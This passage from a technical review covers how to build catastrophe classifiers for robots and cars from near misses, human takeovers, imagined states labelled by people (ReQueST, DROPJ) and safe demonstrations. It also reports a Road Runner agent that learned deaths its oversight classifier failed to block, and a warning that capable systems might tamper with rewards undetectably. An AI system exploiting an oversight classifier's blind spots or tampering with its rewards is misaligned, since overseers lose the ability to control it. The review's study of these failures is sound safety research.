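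*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) applied this method to 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami. Most earlier studies of this kind covered only conflicts between vehicles, but this one also includes near misses with kerbs and medians, which are closer to the cliff robot's problem. The distribution varies with the road layout and the vehicles' speeds and distances, so the estimated risk changes from one interaction to the next. The paper reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.89, but it defines crash risk as the probability that time to collision will fall below a critical value, which requires less extrapolation than predicting an actual collision.

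*Simulating the Unseen* criticizes extreme value theory for relying on strong assumptions about the tail of the distribution that are hard to verify. It describes near-miss measures as reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. It also notes that a great many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers do not agree on which threshold indicates danger.

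### How much a thousand near misses add

The same paper nevertheless argues that adding near misses makes crash prediction much more precise. The relative error of an estimated crash rate is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of crashes, $Np$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $p$ is the probability of a crash. Counting near misses as positive examples too raises the number under the square root to $N(p+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of a near miss.

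If a million samples include 10 crashes and 1,000 near misses, the estimated crash rate has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%. The combined rate of crashes and near misses has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{1{,}010}$, or 3%, but it is about 100 times the crash rate.

To get back to the crash rate, the researchers would have to multiply the combined rate by the share of these events that are crashes. Their best estimate of this share is 10 in 1,010, and its relative error is about 31%, because it still depends on only 10 crashes. Combining the two errors gives

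$$\sqrt{0.031^2 + 0.315^2} \approx 0.32,$$

which is the error they started with. Near misses make the estimated crash rate more precise only if the researchers have other evidence about how often a near miss turns into a crash.

Near misses can still help a classifier learn where the danger is. Suppose the cliff robot has had 60 near misses at one bend and 20 at another. If there is normally one fall for every 100 near misses, the expected numbers of falls are 0.6 and 0.2, so the engineers would learn almost nothing from counting falls. Counting near misses correctly ranks the first bend as more dangerous. But if the second bend has loose gravel, and there is one fall for every 10 near misses there, its expected number of falls is 2 and the ranking is wrong.

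Another weakness of the argument is that it defines a near miss as an event whose estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold, and a model has to make that estimate. If the model can't yet recognize a dangerous situation, it won't select the near misses that would train it to do so.

### Learning collision risk from ordinary driving

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) estimates collision risk without needing to select near misses. It trains a neural network on ordinary driving to predict how much space drivers normally leave in a given situation. The network takes in features such as the speeds and directions of two vehicles and outputs a probability distribution for the gap between them. The risk score is the probability that a normal gap would be larger than the observed one.

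For example, suppose the network predicts a median gap of 20 m at a certain speed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the gap. A gap of 8 m is smaller than about 97% of normal gaps, so its score is 0.97. In slow traffic, where the median might be 8 m, the same gap would score 0.5.

This method needs no crashes for training, so researchers can use as much ordinary driving as they can record. But the score reflects how unusual a gap is, which doesn't always match how dangerous it is. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, the network will learn that this is normal. A robot parked 10 cm from a cliff edge would also get a low score if it often parked there.

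### Learning from comparisons

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, use crashes and near misses, but they don't assign a danger score to each moment. They train a network to tell which of two moments is more dangerous, and obtain the answers by following simple rules:

- Within a recorded conflict, a later moment is more dangerous than an earlier one, up to the moment of impact or closest approach.
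- A moment from a conflict is more dangerous than a moment from normal driving.
- If the researchers alter a recorded moment by shrinking the gap or raising the closing speed, the altered version is more dangerous than the original.

The network gives each moment $o$ a score $R(o)$, and the probability that moment $a$ is more dangerous than moment $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

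If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers more probable. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the researchers also tie the moments closest to impact to a fixed high score.

They trained the network on 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, drawing about 10,000 pairs for each round. They then tested it on held-out 100-Car events and on crashes from SHRP 2, which they had not used in training. The table compares the network with a two-dimensional version of time to collision and with Jiao and colleagues' network. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 90% of the dangerous events. Warning time is the average for the events caught, at the best threshold that keeps precision at 90% or more.

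| Method | Precision, 100-Car | Warning time, 100-Car | Precision, SHRP 2 | Warning time, SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 65% | 3.3 s | 0 | 1.8 s |
| Normal gaps (Jiao) | 97% | 3.5 s | 94% | 2.6 s |
| Comparisons | 99% | 4.3 s | 94% | 6.0 s |

The zero probably means no threshold caught 90% of the SHRP 2 crashes, because time to collision is infinite for vehicles that are not yet on a collision course. The comparison-trained network was no more precise on SHRP 2 than the network trained on normal gaps, but it gave warnings more than three seconds earlier.

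Some of that lead may come from the second rule, which treats every moment of a conflict as more dangerous than any moment of normal driving. A conflict recording can begin several seconds before anything goes wrong, so the network may learn to raise the alarm at harmless moments that precede trouble. The reported precision also depends on dangerous events being common in the test set. On the 100-Car data, 99% precision corresponds to about one false alarm in 129 safe sequences. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, the same network would raise about 80 false alarms for every true one.

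The researchers also compared sources of training pairs, using the area under the part of the ROC curve where the network catches at least 90% of dangerous events. A perfect network would score 1, and random scores would get 0.05. Pairs from within conflicts reached 0.91 on their own, and pairs of conflict and normal moments reached 0.90. Pairs with altered moments levelled off at about 0.61. A network trained only on pairs from a driving simulator scored about 0.20. Adding simulated pairs to a small set of real events raised the score from 0.71 to about 0.84, but adding them to a larger set made almost no difference.

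### Human takeovers as precursors

Many robots and self-driving cars are tested with a person ready to take control. Each takeover means that person thought the system was about to fail, much like the blocked actions in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments. The testers don't need to define a sign of danger, because they can rely on the person's judgement.

LaND, a system that Kahn, Abbeel and Levine described in 2020, learns directly from near misses. A small wheeled robot drives along pavements while a person follows it and takes over whenever it is about to leave the pavement or hit something. The researchers train a neural network to predict the probability of a takeover at each step of a planned sequence of steering commands, given the robot's camera image. The robot then chooses commands with a low predicted probability of takeover. The network is close to a catastrophe classifier,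 since it scores an action before the robot carries it out.

When a supervisor blocks an action, nobody sees whether the supervisor's fear was justified. A nervous supervisor may stop a robot a metre from a cliff edge, while a distracted one may not stop it at all. A classifier trained on these interventions will learn the supervisors' habits as well as which situations are dangerous.

To deal with the first problem, the self-driving car company Waymo simulated what would probably have happened in its tests on public roads if the safety driver had not taken over, including how other road users might have reacted. In a 2020 report on the tests, it counted the simulated collisions alongside the real ones.

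The cliff robot's engineers could do the same with 100 takeovers. If the robot falls in eight of the simulations, they can label its intended actions in those eight as dangerous. They should be more cautious about labeling the other 92 as safe, because the simulator might have the wrong friction. They could leave out the cases where the robot stops only just in time. Each simulation covers only the few seconds after a real event, so it is less likely to go badly wrong than a simulation of a whole journey. Simulating takeovers can't correct for the times when the supervisor should have taken over and didn't, unless the engineers also simulate moments without a takeover.

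### The nuclear industry's accident precursors

Nuclear regulators have to learn from near misses because reactor core damage is very rare and unacceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program examines events at working nuclear plants, such as a failed pump or a loss of outside power. Analysts put each event into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed.

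For example, suppose inspectors find that one of two backup generators has been broken for a month. If the chance of losing outside power in that month was 1 in 100, and the chance that the other generator would then have failed was 1 in 50, the probability of losing all power was 1 in 5,000. If the chance of core damage after that was 1 in 10, the event has a score of 1 in 50,000. Because nothing dramatic happened, a search for close calls might have missed the event.

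Engineers could use such probabilities as training targets for a catastrophe classifier. If 1,000 near misses have an average probability of 0.01, they count as 10 expected catastrophes instead of 1,000 actual ones, which corrects the inflated rate in the earlier example. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the probabilities. A nuclear plant has a limited number of safety systems, which engineers designed and test regularly, so they can estimate how often each one fails. The probabilities are harder to estimate for a busy road, because nobody has a complete list of everything that might prevent a collision.

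### The selection problem

A near miss is an event in which something prevented a catastrophe, often a person who noticed the danger and acted. Catastrophes may mostly be events in which nobody intervened.

Suppose the 1,000 near misses and 10 crashes in the earlier example have two causes. Other cars cutting in cause 990 of the near misses but only two of the crashes, because drivers who are awake usually brake in time. Drivers falling asleep cause the other 10 near misses and eight crashes. Falling asleep therefore causes 80% of the crashes but only 1% of the near misses, and less than 2% of all the events combined. A classifier trained on the combined data would learn mostly about cars cutting in and very little about sleep. This dilution could explain why adding near-crashes made the contributing factors in the 100-Car study look less risky.

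Even if near misses and crashes have different causes, their numbers could be strongly correlated across roads, for instance because busy roads have more of both. Li, Shahane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing causes requires expert knowledge and detailed crash investigations, while most validation studies rely on correlation.

The appendix to *Simulating the Unseen* describes a related problem. Whether a situation ends in a crash depends on the vehicles' movements, on conditions such as the road surface, and on the driver's attention and reaction time. Recordings usually capture the movements much better than the other factors. Two cars may approach a junction in the same way, but one driver is alert and the other is looking at a phone. If only the alert driver's case appears among the near misses, the classifier will learn that the situation is easier to escape than it is.

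Engineers can reduce the bias by choosing signs of danger that don't depend on a successful response. Hard braking is a poor sign because a sleeping driver doesn't brake. A car drifting out of its lane is a better one, since it can also reveal a sleeping driver who was lucky that the next lane was empty. For the cliff robot, engineers could collect every case where a wheel came within 10 cm of the edge, whether or not the robot reacted.

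Engineers can also compare their near misses with any recorded catastrophes, even if there are only a few. If investigators attribute eight of ten crashes to a cause that hardly appears among the near misses, the engineers know they need to find examples of that cause elsewhere.

Some catastrophes have no near misses to collect. For example, an edge may crumble under a parked robot without any warning in earlier logs, because the robot was stationary and every previous edge held. Someone has to think of that failure before it happens and describe a state in which it could occur.

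## Asking people to label hypothetical states

Besides near misses, people can judge situations that have not occurred, such as a robot parked on an edge that is about to crumble, as long as someone can show or describe them. Researchers turned to these hypothetical situations because an older method, which asks people to judge an agent's real actions just before it carries them out, takes a lot of human labor.

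### Blocking actions by hand

In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a person watched a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate these decisions, and the network did the blocking while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The network prevented all catastrophes in Pong, where the agent had to keep its paddle out of a forbidden zone, and in Space Invaders, where it was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. In Pong, the network still prevented catastrophes when the agent had previously been trained with rewards for entering the zone. It reduced but did not eliminate catastrophes in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as one. Deaths fell from one every 200 frames without oversight to one every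 10,000.

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. Training therefore rewarded any well-timed death that the network failed to block. An early version of the network worked well for about 16 million frames. The agent then began to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The network presumably missed these deaths because that position looked unlike anything in its training data.

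The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so label errors had caused much of the problem. The remaining deaths show a risk of using a catastrophe classifier to control an agent that is still learning. If a forbidden action is rewarded, the agent effectively searches for the classifier's false negatives as it explores at random.

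### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train such a network as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person spends on each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the network needs to learn from. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

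Pong took little human time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay out, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone this reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. The researchers also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

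Nearly all of this time is spent watching safe behaviour. If a program generated the states instead, and half of them were dangerous, $\rho$ would be 2 and the 120 examples would take just over three minutes. Even if each state took ten times as long to judge and the network needed ten times as many catastrophes, the work would take only about five hours.

### How ReQueST chooses what to ask

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), which generates hypothetical states for people to label. The method is designed to teach an agent both its task and the dangers to avoid.

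The method starts with a world model, normally trained on recorded trajectories. The model can generate new trajectories and also estimate how likely each one is. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each later state, given the state and action before it:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A program then searches for an imagined trajectory $\tau$ that is worth showing to a person. It runs a separate search for each of four kinds of query:

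- Uncertain trajectories, on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The reward model is a set of neural networks that predict the person's labels.
- Trajectories with a high predicted reward. Some of these are bad behaviour that the reward model has mistaken for good.
- Trajectories with a low predicted reward, which supply examples of danger.
- Novel trajectories, which differ from everything the person has already labelled.

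The person labels each step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". The program retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and searches for new queries. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with what they see in the queries. For example, if the trajectories with the highest predicted reward still include a drive off the cliff, the reward model is not ready.

When the loop ends, the agent uses the world model to plan actions with a high predicted reward. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would therefore have a predicted reward of $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. Engineers who want only a catastrophe classifier could keep the predicted probability of "unsafe" and block any action for which it exceeds a threshold.

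The uncertainty search measures disagreement, which is different from doubt. It compares each network's prediction $p_i$ with the average prediction $\bar p$ of all $m$ networks, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

Suppose there are only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". If two networks give a state a 90% chance of being unsafe and two give it 10%, the disagreement is 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the disagreement is zero, even though none of them can tell whether the state is safe. The novelty search can help here, since it doesn't depend on the networks' predictions.

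### Keeping the questions realistic

An unrestricted search can produce images that make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is the score for one of the four kinds of query and $\lambda$ is the realism weight. Because $\log p(\tau)$ is lower for less likely trajectories, a larger $\lambda$ penalizes them more. The table shows how the weight might affect a search for dangerous trajectories of the cliff robot, with invented scores.

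| Imagined trajectory | $J$ | $\log p$ | Total, $\lambda = 0$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floats upside down through the rock | 8 | −60 | **8** | 2 | −22 |
| Drives over the edge | 5 | −20 | 5 | **3** | −5 |
| Drives along the path | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0.5 | **−1.5** |

With no realism weight, the program generates a floating robot for people to label, and with a weight of 0.5 it generates an ordinary drive. Only the setting between these two produces a useful question. The right weight is hard to find in advance because a world model trained on careful driving also assigns a low probability to a fall, so penalizing unrealistic states partly penalizes catastrophes too.

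The best weight in the experiments depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing handwritten digits, while a navigation task needed a weight of zero. In a car-racing video game, the researchers got the best results by forcing every imagined step to follow from the world model's predictions. They also tried leaving out one kind of query at a time. In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance the most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program searched for ways to make it happen.

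### A trap the agent never visited

The navigation task is the clearest demonstration of learning about danger without experiencing it. An agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training, it starts in the corner opposite the trap and rarely gets near the trap. In the test, it starts in the corner next to the trap and must go around it to reach the goal.

ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe, although the agent visited none of them during query generation or reward model training. In the test, the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used labels for real trajectories from the training environment, failed to identify any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

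This test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is learning the world model from data. Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement rule themselves, setting the next position to the current one plus the chosen velocity and some random noise. Each query was a single step that could end anywhere in the square, including inside the trap. The users were simulated by a program that always gave the correct label. The result therefore shows that the search can find an unknown danger if the world model can represent it and the user can recognize it.

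In the navigation and digit tasks, ReQueST lost its advantage over the methods that used real examples when the researchers tested it under the same starting conditions as in training, doing about as well or worse. It still beat those methods in the car-racing game, where training and test always had the same starting conditions. This was mostly because the other methods' queries lacked variety and rarely showed unsafe states. Imagined states are most useful for situations that real trajectories rarely or never reach.

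In the racing game, the world model was trained on data from random driving. Random driving can leave the road, so the car may have entered unsafe states before the first query. The researchers point out that a team could reuse the same world model for many tasks, so it wouldn't have to repeat those visits for each one. That is reasonable for a video game but not for catastrophes. They suggest safe demonstrations as an alternative to random driving.

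### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried this alternative with human contractors. The agent sees a simulated arena in first person and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere, including the edges, without falling off. In those 160 hours, they recorded about 15,000 trajectories for training the world model. Labelling took another 10 hours. Contractors watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They rated 500 clips of random actions, then 200 more that the program had generated by maximizing or minimizing the predicted reward.

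To act, the agent simulates 128 random sequences of 100 actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first 50 actions and then plans again.

The agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. All of those falls were contractors' mistakes during exploration, and each would have been a catastrophe on a real cliff. The researchers argue that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

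The count also leaves out one way the project relied on failures being harmless. The researchers could not tell from held-out labels which reward model would produce the best agent, so they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in the real world.

### Why removing the falls made little difference

The contractors' recordings included some falls, so Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe trajectory, retrained the world model, collected new labels on its clips and trained new reward models. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one.

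This is surprising because the robot world models described earlier often predicted success for actions that failed. The labelling instructions probably explain much of the difference. Contractors had to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, whether or not it fell. The world model therefore only had to predict views from near the edge, which were common in the safe recordings. If the contractors had marked only falls as dangerous, a model trained on the filtered recordings might never have generated a fall for them to label.

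The recordings also contained many different actions from similar positions, because contractors were exploring instead of repeating a task and the software randomly varied how far each key press moved the agent. A world model trained on such data is less likely to ignore the action than one trained on recordings of a competent robot's routine. The researchers tested neither explanation. Repeating the experiment with low scores for falls alone would show how much the labels matter.

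Labelling the approach to danger works only if the agent can do its task while staying away from the danger. In the block-lifting task described earlier, the robot arm had to touch the neighbouring blocks, so proximity would have been a useless label, and the world model had to predict whether the blocks would topple. Latent safety filters for tasks like this usually learn from failures. Cao and Bansal, for example, trained the world models for all the filters they compared on both failed and successful runs.

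### Letting people crash in a learned simulator

Searching for queries takes a lot of computation, and in ReQueST the person has to wait for each new round. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a person who controls the agent inside the world model. The method, DROPJ, first trains the model on past recordings. The person then plays in it for a few minutes and can crash as often as they like. In one test game, a car had to stay on a track and avoid potholes and other cars.

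The program cuts the imagined drives into clips and shows them in pairs. The person says which clip is better and whether safety was the reason. A reward model then learns to predict the probability that the person prefers the first clip. To compute this probability, it applies the same formula as the comparison-trained driving network in the previous section to the difference $d$ between the two clips' total predicted rewards.

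The target for this probability depends on why the person chose the clip. In the paper's example, the target is 0.75 if the person prefers the first clip for an ordinary reason, such as faster progress, and 1 if the second clip is unsafe. Training towards 0.75 stops widening the gap $d$ when it reaches $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, while training towards 1 keeps widening it, so unsafe behaviour ends up with a much lower reward than slow driving.

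In experiments with real users, playing in the world model needed much less computing time than other ways of generating clips. Giving reasons improved the aspects of safety that users had named, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects. For a catastrophe classifier, the answers about safety are more useful than the preferences, because a person may prefer one of two clips even when both show a crash and neither is acceptable.

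A player will try only the dangers they think of, while ReQueST searches for mistakes in the reward model that nobody has anticipated. A team could use both methods, first having a player crash deliberately for an hour and then searching for states the classifier still gets wrong.

### Building hazards from hospital reports

ReQueST and DROPJ can show only what a world model can generate for one system. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV data sets instead describe everyday hazards that a household or workplace robot might meet. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built them from two main sources.

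The first is a US surveillance system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. A language model used 338,265 reports for 2023 to write scenarios in the injured person's voice, with some actions that would make the injury more likely and others less likely. For example, a school caretaker who has just mopped the corridor can put up warning signs or leave without them. Unlike near misses, these reports record actual harm, and they include many rare accidents. But they describe people's accidents, so they may miss injuries that only a robot would cause.

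The second source is ordinary images of homes and offices. A language model that can interpret images proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it. The language model then writes several contexts for the scene, each with safe and unsafe instructions. For example, cutting through a table leg with a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. These matched examples resemble the pairs of good and bad actions that helped repair world models.

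Many of the generated instructions were obviously good or bad even without the image, so a classifier could score well on them and still be unable to recognize danger in a scene. The researchers added 59 hand-collected images where the right answer depends on what the picture shows. They also made some injury questions harder by having a language model add details until the correct answer changed, which produced examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

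The data sets contain about 2.9 million actions and instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them, all in the validation sets. In the training sets, the models that wrote the examples also labelled them, as with many synthetic records for language-model agents. With the best set of written safety rules in its prompt, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false negatives. The people and the model were also judging whether an instruction was undesirable, which covers much more than catastrophes.

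### Asking when it would be too late

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of this method, in which a video generator turns injury reports into clips of five to ten seconds that show a safe situation becoming dangerous. Five people watch each clip and mark the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.

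The researchers discarded clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. They also required at least 60% agreement among raters and a standard deviation below one second in the marked times, which left 287 clips. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous situations where a classifier would benefit most from labels. A one-second error can also make the difference in whether a car stops in time, as in the earlier braking example.

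The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. Models were worse at recognizing risks in videos than in written scenarios, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing autonomous robots, Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

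*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also separates judgements of a single moment from judgements of a sequence. Its benchmark has 1,092 single-moment tasks and 540 sequence tasks, and the team prepared another 40,000 examples for safety training.

### Replacing the person with a model

If a model's judgements were good enough, it could label far more imagined states than people could. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models as labellers for robot-arm tasks. Each model received two camera views and a written rule about objects to avoid, then judged whether the robot had broken the rule. A safety filter can treat a "failure" answer as a negative margin and a "no failure" answer as a positive one, then use reachability to find the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

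A written rule lets the same labeller handle a new danger without new training examples. But a failure in this test meant the robot had moved an object from its original position, which a single picture doesn't always show. A cup 10 cm from where it started looks the same as a cup that has always been there. The researchers therefore also tested the models on short sequences.

The images came from simulated tasks, and robots broke a rule in 88.6% of the runs. A world model's images can be blurred or wrong in ways that a simulator's are not, so a labelling model that does well on this test could still fail on imagined futures. A team could check by having people and the labelling model label the same few hundred imagined clips, then looking closely at any that only the people marked as dangerous.

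### Dangers that people can't recognize

Labels are less reliable when the labeller cannot see clearly what is happening. Rahtz and colleagues' world model sometimes produced scenes that turned into a jumble of colours. They told contractors to give these frames a score of zero, the same as for a harmless view of a wall. This was sensible for a game about apples, but it would be dangerous for a catastrophe classifier, because world models are most likely to blur events missing from their training data, such as falls. The engineers should leave such frames out or treat them as dangerous.

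Using several labellers reduces the number of dangerous states missed through carelessness. Suppose each person misses 5% of dangerous states, and the engineers label a state "dangerous" if any of three people does. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only about one dangerous state in 8,000. This rule also produces more false positives. If each person wrongly flags 10% of safe states, also independently, the three together will flag 27%. But mistakes often have a common cause. If the picture doesn't show that the rock is wet, all three people will make the same mistake, and adding a fourth will not help.

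Labellers can recognise a robot falling in a clip, but some harms develop too slowly or are too complicated to judge that way. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of managing a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. A labeller can't tell from a clip whether a change to the bus timetable will cause problems next month.

Other dangers give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the grip fails, and then it is almost certain to break. There is no intermediate state like standing too close to the edge, so a world model trained only on safe recordings can't generate one for people to label. The researchers suggest training the model on drops of plastic cups and hoping it generalizes. Alternatively, the agent might avoid the danger by staying close to behaviour that people rated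 highly, such as keeping the gripper closed.

That alternative fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as it did in the second version of their arena. There, the distance between two red blocks determined a standard agent's reward, so the agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent could still do the task because the researchers had told contractors that the blocks were off limits, and the contractors gave a low score whenever the agent came too close to one. Rahtz and colleagues warn that a more capable system might tamper with its rewards in ways that people would not recognize and would therefore label as safe.

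## Learning from demonstrations and safe operation

A competent driver can steer the cliff robot along its path all day without a fall. Recordings of this driving are easy to collect, but they contain only safe states. To get examples of danger, engineers have to make assumptions about the states missing from the recordings.

If a driver passed up a shorter route, engineers can assume that something on it is probably forbidden, but they need to know what the driver was trying to do. They can also treat any state far from all the recorded ones as possibly dangerous. This requires only a measure of distance, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because drivers leave most places unvisited for no particular reason.

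### Inferring a forbidden cell from a detour

Suppose a driver takes nine steps to reach a goal when five would do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn such observations into a calculation. They assume that the driver prefers routes with a high reward but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of a route $\xi$ is

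$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R$ is the route's reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the driver pursues it. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted routes. Forbidding a cell removes every route through it from this sum, which makes the remaining routes more probable.

Suppose the grid has only three routes, each step gives a reward of $-1$, and $\beta$ is 1. The five-step route passes through cell A, the seven-step route passes through cell B, and the nine-step route avoids both.

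| Forbidden cells | Five steps | Seven steps | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 12% | 1.6% |
| B | 98% | n/a | 1.8% |
| A | n/a | 88% | 12% |
| A and B | n/a | n/a | 100% |

Forbidding A makes the driver's choice about seven times as probable, while forbidding B alone hardly changes that probability, so the program forbids A first. It then forbids B, the next cell that removes the most probability without ruling out a recorded route. It stops when forbidding another cell would barely improve the fit. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid every cell the driver had not visited.

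Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing it without the obstacle. The program found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and marked three clear ones.

### Careless drivers and misjudged rewards

The inference is much weaker if the driver wanders. With $\beta = 0.1$, the nine-step route has a probability of 27% even if nothing is forbidden. Engineers who still assume $\beta$ is 1 will forbid two harmless cells.

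Careless demonstrations can also hide a real danger. The method can't forbid a cell that appears in even one demonstration, so if one driver in a hundred cuts across A unharmed, the program has to treat A as permitted. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

Misjudging the reward causes similar trouble. The driver may have avoided the short route because it is steep and drains the battery. If the engineers' reward counts only steps, they will mistake a steep cell for a forbidden one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that this calculation assumes valid demonstrations and known rewards.

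Even with perfect drivers and the right reward, the method finds only dangers that the reward would otherwise have led drivers into. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry forbade diagonal moves up and to the left and placed the goal to the right. The program did not identify this constraint, because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. For the same reason, it would miss a cliff behind the cliff robot's starting point, and the classifier would give no warning if the robot later received a goal in that direction.

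### Barrier functions and artificial unsafe points

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, need no reward, but they do need an accurate model of how the system moves. They learn a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive or zero in the states it certifies as safe. In every state, at least one available action must also prevent $h$ from falling too quickly. In its simplest form, the condition is

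$$\dot h(x,a) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

For example, let $h$ be the cliff robot's distance from the edge in metres, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. Two metres from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to 2 m/s. At 40 centimetres the limit is 0.4 m/s, and at the edge it is zero. If the policy proposes a faster approach, a filter substitutes the closest command that meets the condition. This choice of $h$ suits a robot that can change speed instantly. If the robot needs room to brake, $h$ must also depend on speed, or the robot could reach a state where no action meets the condition.

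The program searches for a function $h$ that is positive at the expert's states and satisfies the condition there under the expert's actions. It also needs states where $h$ should be negative, which the demonstrations don't include. To create them, it takes the union of small balls around the recorded states and places artificial points in a thin layer just outside this region. It then requires $h$ to be negative at all of these points.

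Nobody checks whether these points are dangerous. If the driver always stayed between one and three metres from the edge and the balls have a radius of 20 centimetres, there will be artificial points about 70 centimetres from the edge, but also at 3.3 metres, on solid ground. Robey and colleagues let engineers omit the points in a pocket that the robot can exit only through the certified region, but this doesn't help with open ground.

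In return, they can prove that a robot that starts inside the certified region will stay there. The proof requires correct equations of motion, closely spaced recordings, limits on how steeply $h$ changes, and balls too small to reach a dangerous state. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At a spacing of one tenth of the region's width, covering the region takes roughly 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six.

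The researchers verified all the conditions in a two-dimensional simulation. The states that were actually safe were those with both coordinates at most 1, but the certified region was only a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. A classifier built this way would almost never pass a dangerous state, but it would flag most of the safe ones. In a second test, with two simulated aircraft, the unsafe points were positions where the aircraft were closer than 1.1 times the minimum separation. Those labels relied on knowing what counts as a collision, so the test doesn't show that the edge of the data is a good substitute for that knowledge.

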